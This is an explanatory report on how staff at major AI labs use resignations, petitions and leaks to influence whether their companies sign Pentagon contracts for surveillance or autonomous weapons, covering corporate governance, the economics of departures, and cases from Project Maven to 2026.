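# Employee influence over AI developers' willingness to refuse risky contracts

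## How AI companies decide on contracts, and where staff can intervene

A handful of companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known of these AI labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. All three have supplied models to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). Some of their engineers and researchers consider parts of that work dangerous or wrong, and have tried to stop it through petitions, resignations and leaks to the press. How far these efforts can succeed depends first on how a company decides to sign a contract and who inside it has the power to refuse.

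### What makes a contract risky

A risky contract is an agreement to supply AI for uses that a substantial group of staff or outside experts consider dangerous or unethical. In 2026 the debate has mainly been about two such uses.

Domestic mass surveillance means monitoring a country's own population rather than named suspects. Governments have long been able to collect or buy location records, purchase histories and social media posts in bulk, but they lacked the people to read it all. Language models can now read it for them. US law permits much of this buying and analysis, so a customer's promise to stay within the law does little to reassure those who object.

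The other use is autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. It requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not forbid such weapons. Critics doubt that present models are reliable enough to choose targets, and ask who would answer for a wrong choice. Defenders of military work reply that an elected government should decide which lawful weapons it fields, and that a lab which refuses leaves the job to a less careful supplier.

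The dispute is about particular uses of AI, not military work in general. When Anthropic signed a two-year, $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. A company's red lines are the limits it will not drop, whatever the customer offers.

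A company can put a limit into practice in three ways, each with a different weakness. A usage policy is the company's general rulebook for customers. Management writes it and can change it, so it is the easiest limit for staff to influence and the easiest to lose. A contract term binds both sides, so neither can drop it alone, and it can override the general policy for one customer. But somebody has to notice a breach before anyone can enforce the term. Technical safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, adding filters that block them, and running the model on the company's own computers so that the company can cut off access. These safeguards don't rely on the customer's good faith, but they have to judge a request by its contents, and an instruction to match names with addresses looks much the same whether the purpose is to take a census or to round people up.

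An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. It removes contractual limits on use and overrides the company's usage policy. Any remaining safeguards depend on what else the parties agree to.

### From first talks to renewal

AI labs publish little about how they approve sales. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company governs itself because the law requires it to disclose so little. The table therefore shows how a large government technology sale usually proceeds, and practice at any one lab may differ.

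| Stage | Who decides | Which staff know | What staff can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First talks | Sales and government-relations managers; top executives if the customer is sensitive | The sales team, a few lawyers and policy staff | Whether the company bids at all, and which uses it rules out from the start |
| Drafting and signature | The chief executive or a deputy, on lawyers' advice | The same people, plus policy and security reviewers | The wording of limits, and any right to inspect or suspend use |
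| Deployment | Engineering and security managers; the customer chooses each actual use | The engineers who adapt and install the model | Safeguards, monitoring, and their own participation |
| Renewal or amendment | Top executives again | Often the whole company, if the press has covered the contract | Whether the work continues, and on what terms |

A company can refuse a contract most easily during the first talks, but only a few people know about it then, and most of them have the job of winning the sale. By the time researchers hear of the contract, the company has usually signed it. Backing out then means breaking a promise to a powerful customer, so staff who object after signing have to ask for much more than those who object earlier.

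Renewal gives a company another chance to refuse a contract, and refusing is easier then because the company can let the contract lapse without breaching it. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. A customer can also prompt a new decision by seeking to change the terms mid-contract. Anthropic's 2026 dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that it remove limits from an arrangement already in force.

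Classification hides most of these stages from staff. To see them, employees need a security clearance, which the US government grants almost only to US citizens, and a reason to know about the project. These requirements exclude most researchers at any lab, and nearly all non-American researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. The contract's details may also be secret. The model may run on government networks, where the company's ordinary monitoring does not reach and uncleared engineers cannot read the records of use. An intermediary can obscure the work further. Anthropic's models, for example, reached classified networks partly through the data platform of Palantir, a defence software company. Cleared employees who see something troubling can raise it inside the project, but they risk prosecution if they tell colleagues or reporters.

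Staff often argue about a contract's wording because they can't see how the technology is used under it. The public learned from press reports in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Most employees probably had no better way of knowing.

### Who holds final authority

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group. In October 2025 the Group became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26 per cent of the shares at the restructuring. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

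Accounts differ on whether only the Foundation can dismiss a director. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general announced that only the Foundation would have that power. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, studied the corporate filings and concluded that the Foundation's right to appoint directors is exclusive but its right to dismiss them is not. If the campaign is right, other shareholders, including staff who own shares, may have a role in removing directors.

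The Foundation's strongest tool is its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the committee's remit as covering safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". Under that wording, the committee could review a contract as a safety matter, but it has no stated authority to choose customers. Stokel-Walker noted that even on releases, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate decides first. The Foundation's and the Group's boards also have mostly the same members. Two Foundation directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the Group's board only as non-voting observers.

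Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*, based on the final prospectus, that this is enough to elect three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic promised in its 2023 account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the trust's share of the board would grow into a majority.

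Neither body runs the business. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. They cannot veto a contract, though they can choose the people who supervise Amodei. Stokel-Walker asked Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier had found no explicit rule in the prospectus that sends such decisions to the board.

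Under Anthropic's structure, outside investors cannot force the company to accept a contract. They cannot outvote the founders, and public benefit status helps protect directors from lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit. The same arrangement would also protect the founders if they signed a contract that their staff opposed.

Google DeepMind has no comparable structure of its own. It is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's cloud business, not DeepMind, sells Gemini to government customers. A DeepMind researcher who objects to a Pentagon contract is therefore objecting to a sale by another part of the company, and the researcher's own managers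 may have had little say in it.

### Whether staff have a vote

Staff have no formal vote on contracts at any of the three companies. Those who own shares may vote as shareholders, but to little effect. Alphabet pays its staff mainly in a class of stock that has no vote. Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares do carry votes, but Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that together they can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the total. Class A shareholders would decide a matter only if the co-founders failed to reach a majority among themselves, because the founders' votes are then divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

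Anthropic, however, has given its employees one narrow power that the other two companies have not given theirs. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock market listing, provides for a Class E stock for all employees except the co-founders. The stock pays nothing and carries voting rights "only on certain limited matters". 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes one of these matters. One of the trust's four directors holds a designated seat. If the trust names someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a staff vote.

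One seat matters because the founders already elect three of the seven directors. If the director in the designated seat sided with them and the trust tried to remove that director, a staff vote could keep a majority of four in place. Mowshowitz (2026) probably had this in mind when concluding, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees cannot start the process. The committee does, and its members include Anthropic's president and co-founder Daniela Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The vote gives staff a voice when the founders and the trust are in conflict, but not when staff oppose the founders over a contract.

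### Exit, voice and loyalty

Without a vote, staff have to rely on informal pressure. The usual terms for it come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what. Voice is more informative, but it takes effort and managers can ignore it.

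Leaving and speaking up can also work against each other. Hirschman observed that Nigeria's state railway did not improve when lorries began to take its traffic, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. A lab whose most worried researchers resign may likewise face less internal pressure to improve.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment to the organisation that affects whether people leave or speak up. Loyal members stay longer than their options alone would suggest. Loyalty can also strengthen voice, because people who mean to stay have more reason to push for change, and because a threat to resign carries more weight from someone who plainly does not want to go. The threat still has to be believable, because managers who are sure that loyal staff will never leave can hear their objections and change nothing.

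Hirschman saw that danger in Lyndon Johnson's administration, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in their posts. Colleagues cast them as the resident dissenters, let them speak, and discounted their objections in advance. Such people often have a serious reason for staying. A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but a researcher who resigns over an autonomous weapon still lives in a world with that weapon and has given up a chance to influence it.

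What exit and voice can achieve depends on leverage, meaning how much harm staff can credibly threaten to do to the company compared with what it gains from the decision they oppose. A contract worth little to a lab can be easy to give up, but one that secures a government's goodwill may be worth far more than its price.

### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- **June 2018:** Google announces that it will not renew its Project Maven contract, after staff protests.
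- **17–21 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman; after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, Altman returns.
- **July 2025:** Anthropic signs its Pentagon contract, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI announces its new structure under the OpenAI Foundation.
- **February 2026:** The Pentagon demands the use of Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refuses; OpenAI and Google accept Pentagon terms during the year, in different forms.
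- **March 2026:** A federal judge blocks the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic, a finding that bars a supplier from covered defence work; later rulings conflict.
- **October 2026:** The Pentagon finishes phasing out Anthropic's products.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading; the founders and the trust still control the board in December.

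## The threat to leave: what departures cost a company

Staff who threaten to resign are trying to make a contract cost the company more than it is worth. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought that staff leverage had never been very direct, and that it came from pointing out a problem and making a controversial project too costly to continue.

Managers usually have to guess how many employees would quit over a contract, because so few hear about it before it is signed. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose on classified networks. A week after the news broke, a DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues still did not know about the deal (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

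### How a possible resignation becomes a cost

The strength of a threat to leave depends on how many people would leave because of the contract and would otherwise have stayed. Large AI companies lose researchers all the time. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese essay on AI pay, cites data from People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, or about fifteen a week. A dozen protest resignations over several months would be hard to notice among that many departures unless the people leaving announced their reasons.

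The number of employees who sign a protest letter is a poor guide to how many will leave. Close to 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter opposing the Pentagon deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Only a handful are publicly known to have resigned over the deal. Managers may also expect to lose some people if they refuse a military contract, since some employees support military work.

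A threat to resign also has to be credible. Leaving can mean giving up unvested shares, access to the best computing resources and a team that took years to build. Managers will believe someone who has another job waiting, or who has publicly promised never to do the work in question.

Groups find it harder to make a credible threat than individuals do. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes research scientist Alex Turner's months-long attempt to stop Google's deal. Turner worried that if several senior people agreed to leave together, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would only have to split them, perhaps by offering the most senior $15 million bonuses to stay. If a few accepted, the rest would no longer know who was still committed, and each would decide that leaving alone was pointless.

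Turner judged that Google would not care about losing 100 ordinary research engineers, because a few hard-to-replace people drive each team. So Turner looked for one person whom Google would be unwilling to lose. The best candidate was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who in 2018 had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

Such people are hard to replace because much of what they know is not written down. Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe". It includes how large to make a model, how to mix its training data, and which shortcuts have already failed. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, from a Chinese financial news site, reports that a rival who hires the right person can acquire this knowledge at once and close much of the gap between the two companies' models. It partly credits Zhou Chang, whom ByteDance hired from Alibaba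 in 2024, for ByteDance's rapid progress on models that handle images and video. It also says that some candidates start revealing their old team's methods in the job interview.

People who resign in protest often don't take their knowledge to a rival. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when the essay appeared. Nolan reported that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, and that Anthropic was the only AI lab to have refused. A researcher who objects to those terms on principle has few places to take what they know. A protest resignation may therefore harm the company less than losing the same person to a better offer.

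### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these quantities combine. It is an illustration with invented figures, and no lab is known to decide this way. Suppose a company signs a contract if:

*contract profit + cost of refusing > (expected departures × cost per departure) + reputational loss*

The expected number of departures is the sum of each person's chance of leaving. If 120 people each have a one-in-ten chance of resigning, the company should expect 12 departures.

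A contract worth $200 million, the size of Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, would earn $60 million at an assumed profit margin of 30 per cent. If each departure costs the company $5 million, ignoring any effect on its reputation, twelve departures would cancel that profit. If the government would also retaliate against a refusal in ways that cost the company $2 billion, refusing would cost $2.06 billion in total, and it would take 412 departures to match that.

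Retaliation is rarely certain in advance, so a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 billion counts as an expected loss of $200 million. This raises the number of departures needed from 12 to 52. The number needed also depends heavily on who leaves, as the table shows. Its figures are the departures needed to match what the company would lose by refusing, rounded up to whole people.

| Cost of each departure | No retaliation | 10% chance of a $2 billion loss | Certain $2 billion loss |
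|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 120 | 520 | 4,120 |
| $5 million | 12 | 52 | 412 |
| $100 million | 1 | 3 | 21 |

A dozen determined researchers might stop an ordinary sale, but several hundred might fail to stop a sale to a customer that can punish the company for refusing. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 showed other labs that such punishment was possible. Nolan noted that Google could now defend its deal by citing the legal and business risks of refusing.

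The calculation leaves out the company's option of paying people to stay. If a $1 million bonus would keep someone whose departure would cost $5 million, the company will pay it, and twelve such objectors will cost it $12 million instead of $60 million. The threat to leave carries its full cost only if money would not persuade the objector to stay.

Staff unrest can also make the customer less willing to buy. Turner quoted a *New York Times* report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered Project Maven and feared the company might back out again. Such reluctance lowers the profit a company can expect from bidding. It did not stop the Pentagon from signing with Google the following month.

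### What AI researchers cost to lose

Pay is a rough starting point for judging whether $5 million is a reasonable cost for one departure. Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the workforce at about 4,000 and the stock awards at 46 per cent of revenue, compared with about 15 per cent at Alphabet.

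When an employee leaves, the company loses work while the post is empty and the replacement is learning, other people's work is delayed, and the company may have to pay a premium to attract the replacement. The departing employee's pay is not itself a loss, because the company stops paying it and pays the replacement instead. A cost of $5 million looks high for an average OpenAI employee, because it implies that the disruption is worth more than three years of stock awards.

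It is far too high for many engineers. Serval, an AI start-up trying to fill 100 engineering posts in autumn 2026, offered a $30,000 signing bonus, a $10,000 holiday, and $30,000 to any employee who referred a successful candidate, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). These terms are generous for ordinary recruitment, but they total only $70,000. Even with several months of lost work added, the first row of the table is probably a better guide for such staff than the second.

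For the best-known researchers, $5 million may be far too low. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to 宁, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the reports and called the sums cheap relative to the value a company creates. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different benefits. Top pay in China is lower. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million, for elite specialists.

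The cost of training explains much of this. One full experiment with a large model can use computing time worth tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes over 100 million (about $14 million), according to 华尔街见闻. Someone who prevents one failed run can save the company as much as they earn in several years. One headhunter told the site that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the initial and most expensive stage of building a model.

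宁 also concludes that companies set these salaries by what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. The premium depends more on the post than on the person in it, and it can vanish when the industry's bottleneck moves elsewhere. A researcher with a lot of leverage over a contract this year may have much less when it comes up for renewal.

A short median tenure does not necessarily mean that employees are quick to leave. In People in AI's data, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers is only 0.8 years, but its research staff also grew by about 150 per cent in a year. At that rate, at least 60 per cent of the researchers must have joined within the past twelve months, so the median would be under a year even if nobody had left.

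Departures also vary in how often they benefit a rival. Over the past year, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's main models, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent, a direct competitor. Google's losses in 2026 included Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, who went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic.

Dean left as well. In August 2026 he and three colleagues announced a start-up, Discovery Loop, on the same day that Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nusca (2026), in *A sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind*, reported that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5 per cent on the Hassabis news, a paper loss of more than $100 billion for a company worth trillions. The fall suggests that the departure of a few leaders can cost a company far more than any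 single Pentagon contract brings in. It does not show the cost of losing one scientist, because Hassabis stayed at Alphabet and investors were also reacting to Dean's exit and a flagship model that was months late.

Even so, a company can limit the damage from departures. Alphabet became a founding investor in Discovery Loop, where former Alphabet employees now work, and will supply the venture's computing power. If the venture succeeds, Alphabet will profit from their work.

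### Do people give up pay for work they approve of?

Managers can buy off an objector who would accept a modest amount of extra pay. Economists have tried to measure how much extra pay people require to do work that conflicts with their principles, mostly in jobs very unlike AI research.

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano posted short jobs on two online marketplaces, Elance and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and randomly chose which prospective workers would read about the employer's social responsibility. Those who read about it asked for less pay, and the strongest performers were willing to give up the most. Her later field experiment, *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021), tested how workers respond when an employer takes a position on a divisive issue. Workers who disagreed with the position became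 less motivated, while those who agreed showed no significant gain. If AI staff react the same way, a controversial contract could demotivate those who oppose it without making those who support it work harder.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real company and advertised data-entry work to more than 1,100 job seekers. They varied both the wage and whether the advertisement presented the work as socially beneficial. The social message raised the number of applicants by 25 per cent, about as much as a 36 per cent wage increase would have. It also attracted more productive people.

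Evidence from long-term jobs is more relevant to AI researchers. *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, by Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu, used Swedish records that link employees to their employers. It found that workers in more environmentally sustainable sectors earned about 9 per cent less than comparable workers elsewhere, and that the gap was wider among the highly skilled. The study could not randomly assign people to jobs, so some of the gap may reflect differences between sectors that the records do not capture.

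Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found that jobs people regard as immoral pay more. Their paper, *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), draws on surveys, Swiss labour-market data and a laboratory experiment. The experiment supported a causal explanation in which employers had to pay extra because many participants disliked doing harm. The participants who minded least took the work.

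None of these studies involved pay close to an AI researcher's, and they dealt mainly with how people choose a job or how hard they work in it, not with resigning in protest. Nine per cent of OpenAI's average stock award is $135,000, and a researcher might well give that up to join a similar lab they considered more ethical. Leaving the industry altogether could cost ten times as much every year, and the studies do not show how many people would do that.

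Recruiters report that top candidates care about more than money. 凤凰网's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), relaying Business Insider, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, pursues the few dozen people it thinks could excel in a given job. When such candidates have several huge offers, they may choose based on whether they believe in the company's mission and team. Recruiters have a professional interest in this view, but it fits the finding that skilled workers care more about what their employer does.

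These preferences may affect a company more through hiring than through resignations. OpenAI's stock awards come to about $6 billion a year. If an unpopular contract forced it to raise them by 1 per cent to attract and keep staff, that would cost $60 million a year even if no one resigned, which equals the profit in the worked example. Managers could easily overlook this cost because nobody would announce it.

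The Zurich study also suggests a risk in resigning on principle. If employees who mind the work leave and people who don't mind it take their places, the company will face fewer objections to the next contract. Hirschman's worry that exit drains an organisation of its critics would then apply to who joins as well as who leaves.

### Resignations over military contracts

Google's Project Maven is the main case in which a company changed course after employees resigned. Fortune (2018) reported in May, citing Gizmodo, that about a dozen employees were leaving over the project and more than 3,000 had signed a petition against it. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract.

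The dozen resignations match the break-even number in the worked example only by coincidence. Google described the contract as a test, the government did not threaten to punish a refusal, and the company could let the work lapse, so even a small cost might be enough to make it withdraw. The resignations also came alongside a large petition and intense press coverage, so nobody can say how much they contributed. They did not end the project, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

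On 7 March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski announced that she had resigned from OpenAI over its new Pentagon agreement. She had joined from Meta in November 2024 to work on hardware and robotics. *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Kalinowski saw an important role for AI in national security, but thought surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". In a further post, quoted in The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*, she called the issue a governance concern and complained that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the guardrails.

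OpenAI quickly played down Kalinowski's position. In a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), the company said that she had handled hardware and operations within the robotics division, had not led the whole division and was not a researcher. The correction matters for leverage because OpenAI was in effect telling outsiders that the people who build its models had stayed.

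Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT and other employees were also protesting, and Nolan does not single out Kalinowski's resignation as the cause. The resignation is best seen as one part of a wider backlash that led to some changes in the contract's wording, though OpenAI kept the contract.

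Google signed its deal the next month despite Turner's efforts. Turner had met Dean for lunch in March and written a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner believes Dean never threatened to leave over Google's own contract, since such a threat would have won at least one binding limit. Turner is guessing from the outcome, and acknowledges that readers cannot check the private conversations behind the account. If Turner is right, Google's staff never used their most powerful threat.

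Dean's later departure does not settle the question. An updated copy of *Why I left Google DeepMind* notes that Pichai held several meetings to persuade Dean and his colleagues to stay, which supports Turner's view of Dean's value. But it says that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal. When Dean left, Google had been bound by the contract for more than three months.

Others did resign over the deal, including Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, who said that management had lost its moral compass. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reported that Mayrhofer would work out his notice until 31 August. When Turner's essay appeared, Turner knew of no other departures over the deal. By August, several employees had publicly given it as their reason for resigning, according to Axios'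 *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, followed in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that would route electricity through power grids more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) traced her doubts to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI tools to Israel's military. The day after the Pentagon deal became public in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society overall.

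Liguori's resignation did produce a concession on employment terms. She published DeepMind's employment agreement, which bars researchers for life from criticising the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend those clauses, including for people who have already signed them. Google has made no comparable move on the Pentagon contract.

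The 2026 resignations did not cause any company to cancel a military contract. Google did withdraw that February from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, but it did so after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. It told the government that it lacked the resources. Google had entered the competition only weeks earlier and had not yet promised to deliver anything, so it could withdraw easily.

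### Scarce talent, layoffs and automation

Employees disagree about whether their bargaining power is growing or shrinking. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs across the technology industry have weakened employees' position since 2018. She said companies want to spend the money on AI, which they think may even replace engineers. A DeepMind researcher in the same article agreed that shrinking workforces make it harder to repeat the Maven campaign.

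By contrast, Steinhorn's sources in DeepMind's London office say that the company worries so much about losing researchers that it has made no layoffs there in years, and that the technology changes too fast for newcomers to catch up easily. The sources are trying to organise a union, so they have good reason to emphasise their strength. Still, their account is consistent with the salaries labs pay.

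Both views can be correct because they concern different people. A large technology company can cut thousands of ordinary jobs while competing fiercely for a few dozen researchers. Few employees could hurt a company most by leaving, and most of the people who sign letters are not among them. Turner's strategy relied on this difference between employees.

The number of possible employers also matters. A recruiter told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, according to ChinaTechNews, that only about a dozen companies in China can still afford to invest heavily in pretraining. That leaves specialists fewer places to use the same skills. These companies' budgets also depend on continued investment. 宁 points out that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026, and expects pay to come under pressure if that spending falls.

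Automation could have a larger effect. As AI takes over more coding and routine experiments, a company will lose less when an ordinary engineer resigns. According to Oreskovic's newsletter, an Anthropic study from early 2026 estimated that language models could in theory handle 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but were being used for only about a third. The second figure is probably already out of date.

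The people who decide what the AI should work on may become more valuable for a time, because each directs more work. A small group could agree on a threat more easily than hundreds of engineers could, but the company would also have fewer people to win over or pay to stay. If AI later takes over much of the research, losing even these people would harm the company less. Some of the DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to unionise now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

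## Petitions, open letters and leaks

An employee gives up far less by signing a letter than by resigning, so many more people will sign. For the same reason, managers learn less from a signature than from a resignation. They can ignore a petition unless it starts to worry customers, put off recruits or affect people whose work the company needs. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is still the clearest success. Most later campaigns against military contracts have failed, and the main exception, at Microsoft in 2025, relied on leaked evidence about how one customer was using the company's services.

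### How objection becomes a cost

Staff have to know about a contract before they can object to it. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which workers or in-house ethicists identify a harm, management decides how to respond, and staff who disagree may then blow the whistle or act together. Staff often don't identify the harm, because secrecy hides many contracts and most engineers work on general components that look nothing like a weapon. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which engineers who worked on such components felt cut off from the consequences of what they built.

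A petition shows managers how many people object, and shows each objector that others agree. A low total can hurt the organisers. By Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's count, 290 Microsoft employees demanded in February 2019 that the company cancel a $479 million contract to supply headsets to the US Army. They made up about 0.2 per cent of the workforce. Managers could treat everyone else's silence as consent, though many employees may not have seen the letter or may have been afraid to sign it.

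A leak takes the dispute outside the company. Sometimes staff leak only the protest letter, which shows reporters that employees are unhappy. Leaked contracts and emails are more damaging because outsiders can use them to check what executives have said. But press interest fades, and a government customer may not care about bad publicity. Employees who leak details of classified work also risk prison.

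*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) describes an exercise in which current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests compared 37 possible actions, four at a time. They rated leaking as high in impact, and higher still in both impact and risk when the leaker went public. Only five people completed the full exercise, and the ratings are opinions, so they are weak evidence of what works.

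Executives usually have to answer in public once the press is involved, but they don't have to give way. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied to the headset letter by saying the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedoms. Microsoft kept the contract, and in 2021 the Army expanded it to as much as $21.9 billion over ten years. Other executives respond by holding meetings, promising a policy and waiting for people to lose interest.

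Letters and petitions remain the usual tactic. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) classified 150 actions that technology workers had taken over ethical issues. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. Boag and colleagues borrow a rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey that workers need more power to win a concession when their employer stands to lose more by granting it. By that rule, a petition alone should win only concessions from which the employer loses little.

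### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google agreed to help that September and supplied machine-learning software that picked out objects and people in the footage and flagged images for human review. The company called the work "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. It also said it was providing only open-source software, which anyone can use for free. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) pointed out that this weakened the protesters' position, since the military could keep using the software even if Google refused payment and withdrew its engineers.

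Many employees first heard of the project in late February 2018, when the contract was about five months old. A leaked internal email soon made the project public, according to Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military*.

Staff then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 people had signed by 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. Gizmodo put the number at nearly 4,000 in May, which was just under 5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce of about 85,000. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give a figure of 5,000.

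Google's managers first tried to persuade the objectors. A spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the work. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting and later hosted debates with speakers on both sides. Google also promised an ethics policy within weeks, but employees were still waiting for it in May. By then about a dozen people were resigning and had explained why in a document that circulated inside the company. More than 90 academics had also published a letter calling on Google to stop, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*.

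Leaks made it harder for managers to defend the contract. Staff had heard that it was worth $9 million, but emails obtained by *The Intercept* put its value at $15 million and showed that Google's sales team expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. The *New York Times* published another email, in which Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, urged colleagues not to mention AI when they announced the deal.

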